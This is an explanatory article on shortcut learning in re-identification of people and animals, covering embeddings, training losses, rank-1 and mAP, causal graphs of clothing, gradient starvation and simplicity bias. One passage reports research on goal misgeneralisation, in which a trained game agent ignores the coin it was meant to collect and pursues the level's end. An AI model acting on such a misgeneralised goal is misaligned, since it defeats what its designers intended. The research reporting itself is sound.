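# Shortcut learning in image matching: how vision models rely on background and clothing colour instead of identity

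## Recognising a person or an animal across photographs

Re-identification means finding images of the same individual taken at different times or by different cameras. Operators of surveillance networks can use it to look for a missing person or a suspect. Ecologists use it to recognise the same leopard or whale from one season to the next, because estimates of population size, survival and movement depend on knowing which animal is which. In both fields computers now do much of the comparing, and they can mistakenly match images by the background, or by the colour of a person's clothes, instead of by identity.

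If an operator searches with a photograph of a woman in a red coat standing in front of a brick wall, the top result may be a stranger in a red coat in front of the same wall, ranked above a photograph of the woman herself that another camera took on a different street. Tian, Yi and colleagues, in *Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification* (2018), showed a real example of the background part of this error. Their system measured a smaller distance between the search image and a different person with a similar background than between two pictures of the same person from two cameras.

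The query is the image used to search, and the gallery is the collection being searched. A false match is an image of a different individual that the system ranks first or accepts as the same individual. Images of a person contain identity cues, which stay with the person across the conditions of use, such as face, body shape and, in video, gait. They also contain context cues, which depend on the occasion, such as the background, lighting, camera and clothing. A model that matches images by their background has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when a correlation it depends on changes.

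The cues that identify an individual animal vary by species. Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, mention coat patterns, the arrangement of scales on a face and the contour of a fin. Biologists identify a whale by the outline of its tail, but in a species whose individuals are told apart by their stripes, the outline may only reflect the animal's pose.

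### From a photograph to a ranked list

A surveillance system first has to find the people in its footage. The survey *Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016) divides a practical system into person detection, tracking and retrieval. Most re-identification researchers work only on retrieval and leave detection and tracking to other branches of computer vision.

The detector draws a rectangle around each person, and the software crops the picture to it. A body does not fill a rectangle, so every crop includes some background, such as pavement, a wall or a shop window. The rectangle also often fits the person poorly. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) used an automatic detector instead of hand-drawn rectangles to produce the gallery crops for Market-1501, a widely used test collection described in *Scalable Person Re-identification*, and many of those crops were off-centre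 or missed part of the body. The software then resizes all crops to the same dimensions, which were 256 by 128 pixels in *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2019).

A neural network turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets the system compare images by distance or angle. The list is much shorter than the number of pixels in the crop. The system of Tian and colleagues uses 256 numbers, and one in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) uses 128. A single number need not stand for anything a person could name, such as height or hair colour, because the system relies on where embeddings lie relative to one another.

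The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In practice, software scales every embedding to length one, as *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) describes. The denominator of the formula is then 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products in the numerator. The software can also compute the gallery embeddings once and store them, so a new search requires only one pass of the query through the network and a round of multiplication.

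Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The query is (1, 0), the stranger by the wall is (0.96, 0.28) and the woman on the other street is (0.80, 0.60). All three have length one. The stranger's similarity to the query is 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96 and the woman's is 0.80, so the stranger ranks first.

Straight-line distance would give the same order. Hermans and colleagues note that for embeddings of length one, the squared distance and the cosine are the same measure, up to a constant factor. The squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**), which is 0.08 for the stranger and 0.40 for the woman. Some papers therefore describe a result as a small distance, while others describe the same result as a high similarity.

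The system sorts the gallery by similarity and shows the operator the top of the list. The list always has a first entry, even if the right person is not in the gallery. A score of 0.96 describes the angle between two embeddings, not a 96 per cent chance that the match is correct. Some applications need a yes or no about one pair of images instead of a list. In the wildlife test in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, receives two photographs side by side and has to decide whether they show the same animal. A system with embeddings can do this by accepting every pair above a chosen similarity.

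Older systems used features that engineers had designed by hand instead of a learned embedding. Upadhyay and colleagues recount that animal programs such as HotSpotter compared stripes, spots and scars in this way, whereas newer models such as MegaDescriptor and MiewID learn one embedding for many species. For people, the most widely used hand-designed feature was colour, according to the 2016 survey by Zheng and colleagues. Designers chose deliberately to use clothing colour. Saghafi, Hussain and colleagues (2015), in *Review of person re-identification techniques*, found that most methods assumed a person's appearance would not change between cameras, and thought the assumption sensible. It often is when a search covers a single afternoon.

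### How the network learns

An image classifier sorts new pictures into the categories it was trained on, such as cats and dogs. A re-identification network also trains on categories, one for each person, but it is tested on different people. Market-1501, for example, contains 1,501 people, divided at random into 750 for training and 751 for testing. The network therefore cannot assign a test photograph to one of its training categories. It can only place the photograph among the other embeddings, using whatever rule it learned for telling the training people apart.

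Training adjusts the network step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification* (Song, Park and Lee, 2025) names two losses as the popular choice in traditional methods, and many systems add them together.

Identity classification treats every training person as a class. Engineers put a temporary last layer on the network, which holds one list of numbers $\mathbf{w}_j$ for each training person *j*. The layer compares the embedding **z** of an image with all of these lists and turns the results into probabilities. In the notation of Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, slightly simplified, the loss for one image of person *y* is

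$$L_{\mathrm{ID}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_y\cdot\mathbf{z}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{z}/\tau)}$$

where *C* is the number of training people and τ is a constant that makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right person. At a probability of 0.7 the loss is about 0.36, and at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. After training, the temporary layer goes in the bin, since its classes are people for whom nobody will search. The embedding remains.

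Triplet loss works on the embeddings directly. It takes three images: an anchor, a second image of the same person (the positive) and an image of somebody else (the negative). With $d_p$ for the distance from anchor to positive, $d_n$ for the distance from anchor to negative, and a margin α, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{triplet}}=\max(0,\;d_p-d_n+\alpha)$$

The loss reaches zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.3 and give an example with $d_p$ = 0.3 and $d_n$ = 0.5. The positive is already closer, but by only 0.2, so a loss of 0.1 remains. Distances of 1.3 and 1.5 give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference. In the invented example of the red coats, the stranger's image is closer, at a distance of about 0.28, than the woman's other image, at about 0.63. The loss is about 0.65, and training on that triplet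 would pull the woman's two images together and push the stranger's away.

Such a triplet may never come up in training. The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images, and most of them soon produce no loss. Hermans and colleagues point out that a network learns nothing from repeated examples of different people in differently coloured clothes. They therefore build each training batch from several pictures each of several people, and for every anchor they select the farthest picture of the same person and the nearest picture of anyone else in the batch. The nearest picture of another person is likely to show someone who looks similar. But a batch is small (72 images, four each of 18 people, in one of their set-ups), and it may not include anyone else wearing the same coat in front of the same wall.

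Identity classification loss divides the embedding space into sectors, one for each training person, which suits comparison by angle, while triplet loss acts on distances. Luo and colleagues put a normalising layer between the two losses so that they would interfere less with each other, and used cosine similarity for the search.

Both formulas contain embeddings and identity labels, but neither has a term that separates the person from the background or the face from the clothing. If a wall happens to distinguish two people in the training set, a network can lower its loss by encoding the wall. Tian and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, criticising existing methods for treating the whole crop as one sample in which every pixel had equal influence.

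### Rank-1 and mAP by hand

According to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025), researchers most often report two scores, rank-1 and mAP. Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top result shows the right individual. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 100 and measures how near the top of the results a system places all the correct images.

For example, a gallery might contain five images, two of which show the woman in the red coat. Precision at each position in the ranking is the share of correct images among those ranked at that position or higher. The system ranks the five images as follows.

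| Position | Image | Correct? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stranger, similar coat, same wall | No | 0/1 |
| 2 | The woman, second camera | Yes | 1/2 |
| 3 | The woman, third camera | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | Another stranger | No | 2/4 |
| 5 | Another stranger | No | 2/5 |

The top result is wrong, so this query adds nothing to rank-1. For average precision (AP), one takes the precision at each position that holds a correct image and divides the sum by the number of correct images:

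$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{3}\right)\approx 0.58$$

If the first two images were swapped, the query would count as a rank-1 success and its AP would rise to (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

Suppose a second query is for a man with two images in a gallery of the same size, and the system ranks one of them first and the other last. The query counts as a full success under rank-1, but its AP is only (1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.70 because the second image was ranked so low. Over the two queries, rank-1 is 50 per cent, and mAP is the mean of 0.58 and 0.70, or about 64 on a scale of 0 to 100.

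The man's case shows why a second score, mAP, is needed. A system can do well on the top result by finding one easy match for each individual, as *Zero-Shot Object Re-Identification in Egocentric Kitchen Videos via Multi-Stage SAM3 Feature Fusion* (2026) notes for household objects, but its mAP is lower if it misses the other matches. A query in Market-1501 has on average 14.8 correct images from other cameras. Zheng and colleagues introduced mAP there because the older measure records only how soon the first correct image appears, so it can be the same whether a system finds all the correct images or only some of them.

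The test ignores images of the query person taken by the query's own camera, because the task is to find people across cameras. Images of other people from that camera stay in the gallery. Every correct answer therefore comes from a different camera, while a wrong answer may share the query's background.

Both scores depend only on the order of the list. Upadhyay and colleagues note that the scores show whether retrieval worked, but not which visual evidence made it work. A system that ranks the woman first because of her face gets the same scores as one that ranks her first because of her coat.

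### Datasets that recur

Much of the research on recognising people uses a few public photo collections. The counts below for Market-1501, CUHK03 and MSMT17 come from Balasubramanian.

- Market-1501 contains 32,668 crops of 1,501 people from six cameras, which its makers placed in front of a campus supermarket at Tsinghua University.
- CUHK03 has 14,097 images of 1,467 people on a university campus, with both hand-drawn and automatic crops, and two cameras recorded each person.
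- MSMT17 is larger, with 126,441 crops of 4,101 people from 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors, at different times and in different weather.
- PRCC is a benchmark for clothes-changing re-identification, in which the person wears different clothes in the images to be matched.
- LTCC is a second clothes-changing benchmark, on which researchers often test the same models as on PRCC.

Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) point out in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* that most methods address the short-term case, in which clothing stays the same, although in practice people reappear after weeks or months in other clothes. Researchers can test both situations with the PRCC and LTCC datasets. *MINER* (2026) supplements the clothes-changing protocol with a same-clothes protocol on PRCC and a "general" one on LTCC, so that researchers can check whether a model that recognises people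 in different clothes still recognises them in the same clothes.

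## When a cue counts as a shortcut

The usual starting point for defining a shortcut is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It treats a trained network as a decision rule that turns an input into an output, and sorts all possible rules into nested sets. The largest set includes rules that solve nothing. A smaller set contains the rules that give the right answers on the training data. Only some of those also pass an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses fresh data from the same source. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which also works on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails out of distribution.

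Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the shapes' positions instead of their outlines. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over size or position. People expect the network to use shape, but the researchers concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

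The same sets apply to re-identification. The people in the training and test halves of Market-1501 passed the same cameras, and each wore the same clothes throughout. Memorising one training person's green rucksack doesn't help a network match the test people, so this rule fails the i.i.d. test and counts as ordinary overfitting. A network that matches images by similar clothing passes that test but fails when people return in other clothes, so it has learned a shortcut. A network that compares faces and body shapes can in principle succeed in both situations.

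### Other formal definitions

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by where it fails. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, start instead from what the task makes relevant. A task predicts target features from input features, and only some of the input features are relevant to solving it as intended. In their notation, slightly simplified, a correlation $c(f_i,f_j)$ between an input feature and a target feature is spurious if

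$$f_i\in F_{\text{input}},\quad f_i\notin F_{\text{relevant}},\quad f_j\in F_{\text{target}}$$

A model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The strength of the correlation makes no difference, so a cue that predicts the target perfectly can still be spurious.

The survey also separates two origins of such correlations. Some exist in the world. For example, water in the background goes with the label "waterbird" because waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature. Clothing correlates with identity for both reasons. People wear their own clothes repeatedly, but when each person in a dataset has exactly one outfit, that is because filming lasted only a short time. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the literature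 treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, although "spurious" more often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily.

The definitions by failure and by relevance usually agree, but not always. At a site where nobody changes coats, a system that matches coats might never fail. It would then have no shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition, but it would have one by the survey's definition if its designers had declared coats irrelevant.

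*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns software that chooses an algorithm for each problem, brings the conditions of use into the formula itself. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part such that

$$z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ in training},\qquad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\ \text{ in deployment}$$

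Here *y* is the target, ⊥ means independence and the vertical bar means "given". During training, the spurious part adds information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it adds none. A coat fits this definition if it helps to tell people apart in training footage from one day but is unrelated to identity in the footage the system will be used on.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut because it fails when the data change, others because its link to the label is not causal, and others because tiny changes to the input overturn it. Their definition compares two features on the cases where they conflict. For clothing and identity, these are pairs of images that show the same person in different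 clothes or different people in the same clothes. The definition is for two-class classification, but the same calculation works for a system that labels two images "same" (1) or "different" (0). The calculation averages the system's answer minus the right answer separately for each kind of pair.

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 60 of 100 pairs that show one person in different clothes, for an average error of −0.6. It also wrongly accepts 30 of 100 pairs that show different people in the same clothes, for an average error of 0.3. The shortcut bias is half the difference, (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. It would be 0 for a system that made no errors on these pairs and 1 for one that relied on clothes alone. One drawback is that the definition is broad. The three researchers prove that if a fully reliable core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative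 to it. This would include a system whose only errors came from blurred pictures.

### Confounding, underspecification and other neighbours

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. In an example from the survey by Steinmann and colleagues, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so they confound habitat and label. Many machine learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. A shortcut does not need a common cause. If a woman chooses to wear a red coat, the coat in the image is an effect of her choice, and a network that recognises her by it is using a shortcut even though nothing confounds her identity and the coat. The survey also gives an abstract version in which A affects B and B affects C, so a model can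 predict C from A, but only until something else determines B.

Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, while a shortcut is a property of a trained model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on an i.i.d. test but behave differently elsewhere. They show that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can produce models with different shortcuts. Two runs of the same procedure could therefore produce one re-identification network that matches coats and another that matches faces.

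Shortcuts also occur without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph. If so, a model needs the ink to get the best possible score on such data, and changing the random seed will not produce a model that scores as well while ignoring it.

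Adversarial examples are images altered to make a model give the wrong answer, usually too slightly for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced many of them to real patterns in the data. They added small perturbations to training images and relabelled each image with the class that the perturbation made a network predict. The new dataset looked mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on it did well on the original, unaltered test images. The invisible patterns therefore help predict the label, but small changes to an image can disrupt them, much as with shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues accept that shortcut learning at least partly explains adversarial examples.

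Some adversarial images do not exploit any predictive pattern in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one trained network. They made images that fooled one network but not its identically trained copies, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network then classified about 86 per cent of these images correctly, compared with under 5 per cent of ordinary adversarial images. By contrast, the photograph of the stranger in the red coat is unaltered, and the coat is a cue anyone can see.

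In systems that act, the closest equivalent to shortcut learning is goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that chooses actions to earn a reward, to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so here too colour mattered more than shape.

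Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for agents trained by reward, and note the resemblance to image models that use unreliable features. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the term to any learning system that could do the intended task but behaves as if it had another goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it perform well. A network that matches clothes would therefore qualify only if brief retraining were enough to make it match people across outfits. If it had never learned to encode faces or body shape, it would be using a shortcut, but this would not count as goal misgeneralisation.

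### The causal graph of clothing and identity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Clothes-Invariant Feature Learning for Cloth-Changing Person Re-ID*, draw the clothing problem as a graph with three variables: the clothes *C*, the image *X* and the identity label *Y*. An arrow runs from *C* to *X* because different clothes produce a different picture, and another runs from *X* to *Y* because the label depends on what the image shows. A third runs from *C* to *Y* because people in a dataset rarely share an outfit, so their clothes reveal the label. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute the third arrow to how researchers collect the data.

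The image and the label are therefore connected by two routes. One is the direct arrow. The other runs backwards from the image to the clothes and then forwards to the label:

$$X\leftarrow C\rightarrow Y$$

This is a backdoor path, a route between two variables that begins with an arrow pointing into the first of them. Ordinary training estimates $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of a label given an image, and so absorbs both routes. One can split this probability up by outfit *c*:

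$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_c P(Y\mid X,c)\,P(c\mid X)$$

The factor $P(c\mid X)$ is where the picture reveals the outfit. An intervention, written *do(X)*, replaces it with $P(c)$, the overall frequency of that outfit in the data:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(Y\mid X,c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose a training set contains two women, Ana and Bea, and two coats, red and blue, which appear equally often. An image shows a red coat. With the red coat in the formula, the probability that the label is Ana is 0.9, which is also the ordinary estimate. With the blue coat in the formula and the rest of the image unchanged, the probability is 0.3. The intervention weights the two coats equally, giving 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The remaining evidence for Ana comes from the rest of the image, such as her build. Li, Lu and colleagues base a training method on this formula.

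Intervening on clothing itself would mean assigning clothes without regard to who wears them. If everyone on a campus drew a coat at random from a common pile each morning, coats would still appear in the photographs but would not help identify their wearers. Random assignment closes the backdoor path by breaking the link between coat and label, whereas the formula closes it by breaking the link between coat and image. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2020) came close to this experiment in *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes*, where they dressed each of a set of characters from the video game Grand Theft Auto V in up to three outfits and changed nothing else about the character. However, the characters changed clothes only between cameras, so a new outfit usually came with a new scene.

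The graph has an arrow from clothes to label, so it makes better sense as a description of how labels and outfits go together in one dataset than as a description of people. People choose their clothes, and clothes don't determine identity. If the graph described people, its arrows would run from the person to the clothes and to the picture, and editing the picture would not change who was in it.

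Li, Lu and colleagues also leave the scene, the camera and the viewpoint out of the graph because, they argue, these usually cannot reveal a person's identity. That too depends on the dataset. If each person in a training set had walked past only one or two of the cameras, the background would also predict the label, and the graph would need a second backdoor path.

### Clothing as evidence

If a child went missing in a shopping centre an hour ago, staff would ask the parents what the child was wearing, and a system that ignored the answer would discard the best evidence available. Clothes cover most of the body, and a camera can record them from behind or from a distance at which a face is a few pixels wide. Wan and colleagues recount that researchers who assumed constant clothing had in mind searches of only minutes or hours. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025)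 also proves, for a regression model, that using a spurious correlation can reduce the error on data like the training data. Under the definition in the 2024 survey, whoever sets the task may declare clothing relevant.

Wan and colleagues disagree, arguing that identity rests on biological traits such as the face, age and body shape, and that clothes, shoes and bags are only outward appearance. A person can take off a coat or pick up a bag within a few minutes, and a suspect may change clothes on purpose. The assumption that clothing stays constant is therefore least reliable for people who have a reason to avoid recognition. Relying on clothing may also lead police to question a stranger dressed like the suspect.

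Both arguments are about how much more often coats match when two images show the same person than when they show different people. The figures in this table are invented.

| Conditions of use | Coats match, same person | Coats match, different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, within an hour | 95% | 2% | 47.5 |
| Same site, three months later | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| School with a uniform, within an hour | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |

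A ratio of 1 would mean that a matching coat is no evidence that two images show the same person. For images taken within an hour of each other, the ratio is almost 50, so clothing is a useful cue. For images taken three months apart, the ratio is only 2, but a network trained on footage from a single hour still weights the coat as heavily as before.

Differing coats do more harm. When two images are taken within an hour of each other, a different coat is strong evidence that they show different people, since coats differ in 5 per cent of same-person pairs and 98 per cent of different-person pairs. After three months the figures are 96 and 98 per cent, so a different coat is almost no evidence of a different person, but the network still ranks the right person lower because of it.

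Whether clothing counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the conditions of use, including the time span, the site, how people there dress and whether anyone has a motive to change clothes. Under the strict formula from the paper on algorithm selection, the coat would not be spurious even after three months, because a ratio of 2 still carries some information. In practice, the coat counts as a shortcut once the correlation has weakened so much that the trained rule fails.

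### Hard cases

The causal graph assumes that people rarely share an outfit, which is false in a school with uniforms. A network trained on footage from the school is unlikely to learn to match uniforms, because doing so hardly lowers its loss. But a network trained on shoppers in their own clothes may return a pupil's classmates when it searches for that pupil. In that case clothing is a shortcut even between images taken within the same hour, where the case for using it is strongest.

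A distinctive bag is better evidence than a common one because few strangers carry the same bag, but its owner can still leave it in a locker or hand it to someone else. A commuter may carry one rucksack for years, through many changes of clothes and several haircuts, so the rucksack may be as dependable as her build in a month-long search for her. But if a thief has just passed a stolen bag to an accomplice, searching for the bag will lead to the accomplice instead of the thief.

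Wan and colleagues first list hairstyle with bags and shoes as outward appearance, but later include it with face, gender, age and build among the features by which a system should recognise their video-game characters. The second view works within their dataset because they changed only the characters' clothes. But a network could learn to match hair, pass the clothes-changing test and then fail to recognise someone after a haircut, so a test that changes only clothing cannot reveal a shortcut through hair.

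Body shape usually counts as an identity cue, but it changes with weight, pregnancy and age, so a system that relies on it may work for months and fail after two years. This makes body shape a shortcut if shortcuts are defined by failure on new data, but not if they are defined by irrelevance to the task, because the designers meant the system to use build and the error only shows that the evidence is out of date. If an identity cue must last through the conditions of use, body shape can qualify for a search spanning a month but not for one spanning a decade.

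Identical twins have visible identity cues that persist but don't distinguish one twin from the other. A system that confuses twins because their faces look alike has used the intended evidence, which was insufficient. Li, Gai and Zhang assume that there is a core feature that matches exactly when the labels match, but a photograph of a twin may not contain one. If the photographs were all taken in one afternoon, the twins' different jackets may be the only visible way to tell them apart, and ignoring clothing would then make the system worse.

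If a leopard never leaves its territory, the same rocks and trees appear behind it year after year, and this correlation exists in the world, not only in the dataset. Steinmann and colleagues would allow habitat as a relevant feature if the task called for it, and habitat is good evidence for guessing which leopard has just passed a given camera. But it is a shortcut when the task is to estimate survival and movement. If the resident dies and another leopard takes over the territory, a system that matches the rocks will record the dead animal as alive. If a young leopard leaves to settle elsewhere, the same system may count it as a new individual.

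## Why training favours the easier cue

Training produces a shortcut when a cue predicts the label in the training data and is easier to learn than the evidence the designers had in mind. In footage from one afternoon, a red coat predicts who is wearing it, and it is probably easier to learn than a face because it is larger and visible from every side.

Encoding the coat lowers the loss only if the coat predicts the label. If the face were as easy to learn as the coat, the network might use both, and a change of clothes would cause fewer matching errors. Researchers have used "easier" to mean either that a cue has a stronger signal, so training increases its weight faster, or that it needs only a simpler rule.

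### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has to tell Ana (label +1) from Bea (label −1), and receives only two numbers for each picture. The colour number is 3 times the label, and the identity number equals the label. Either would be enough for a perfect answer, but colour has three times the strength. The model multiplies the numbers by the weights $w_c$ and $w_i$ and adds the results to get a score. The margin *m* is the score times the label, so it is positive when the model is right. For every training picture,

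$$m=3w_c+w_i,\qquad L=\log(1+e^{-m})$$

where *L* is the logistic loss. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=\frac{3}{1+e^{m}},\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The two expressions differ only by the factor 3, so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1 throughout training. At the start *m* is 0, and a first step of size 1 takes the weights to 1.5 and 0.5. The margin is then 3 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 5, and the model gives the right label a probability of 99.3 per cent. Colour contributes 4.5 of that 5, nine times as much as the other cue, because both its number and its weight are three times as large.

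If Ana and Bea swap coats, the colour number changes sign and the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 98 per cent. If both women wear grey, the colour number is 0 and the margin is 0.5, so the model gives the right label a probability of 62 per cent. It has learned something about identity, but not enough to outweigh coat colour. More training makes the error after a swap worse: with weights of 3 and 1, the training margin is 10 and the margin after a swap is −8.

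The identity weight stays small because, by the second training step, colour has already removed nearly all the loss, leaving little to drive learning. With the margin at 5, that step adds only 0.0067 to the identity weight. If both women had worn grey throughout training, the first step would still have brought the identity weight to 0.5, but the second would have added 0.38, about 56 times as much.

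### Gradient starvation

Once a network uses one feature to classify an image correctly, that image contributes little to later training steps, so the network learns little more from the image's other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers a more general theory.

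The researchers first showed this with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. The network then used only horizontal position, even though its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and the usual methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

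In the paper's definition, each feature *j* has a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to that feature at the end of training. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

which means that making *i* stronger leaves the network less responsive to *j*. The researchers prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. Their proof covers two classes, two features and extremely wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their weights. Ana and Bea's case is even simpler than the theorem's. Their two cues never disagree in training, so the paper's mathematics would count them as a single feature.

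An experiment with coloured digits tested the idea on a more ordinary network, which had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label 80 to 90 per cent of the time in training, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. The researchers also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a network using shape alone could score at most 75 per cent. The network scored 23.7 per cent on the test. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0 per cent, so the shapes were learnable and colour had interfered with learning them.

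Adding a penalty on large outputs raised the score to 68.4 per cent. The penalised network still used colour, and when shown colour alone it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the network trained without the penalty. But it had also learned shape, and its predictions from colour were less confident. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers tuned their settings on the test data, so 68.4 per cent is probably an overestimate.

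Starvation can also help when the dominant feature still predicts the label at test time, because neglecting the weaker features keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. The paper compares the harmful case to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but once a network has done so, it stops learning chess.

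### Simplicity bias

The numbers for Ana's coat and her identity differ only in strength, since in both cases the model checks whether the number is above zero. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied features that need rules of different complexity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature is simple if a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and complex if the two kinds alternate in, say, five bands.

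Their main artificial dataset described each example by 50 numerical features, one simple and 49 banded, and any one of them was enough to predict the label perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the examples after training, the networks did no better than guessing. When they shuffled all the banded features instead, the networks' answers and confidence did not change. The result was the same with 249 banded features and one simple one. But when the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the same kinds of network learned the banded ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

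In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. The digit 0 always appeared with a car and the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is not the best predictor. In another dataset, it could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while each banded feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on test data from the same source. This suggests that a re-identification model may rely on a person's coat even when another cue predicts identity better.

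Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer weights the simple feature far more heavily than the complex one, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. But their evidence comes from data they built, and they only conjecture that the result extends to natural images. That extension depends on the hypothesis that the features people call spurious are usually the simple ones. This is plausible for coat colour, but the definition gives no practical way to count the pieces needed to recognise a face in a street photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue that the field depends on partly artificial data because it lacks a general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous account covers only networks with one hidden layer.

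A model's preference for simple rules can cause harm even if the model doesn't rely on a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this preference can disadvantage a group whose examples are harder to learn, even when the training data contain equal numbers from each group.

### Early evidence from backgrounds

Evidence from natural photographs predates most of this theory. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph any animal that triggers them. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, in 15 animal classes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites and tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days, and on pictures from nine sites that were not in the training data.

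| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

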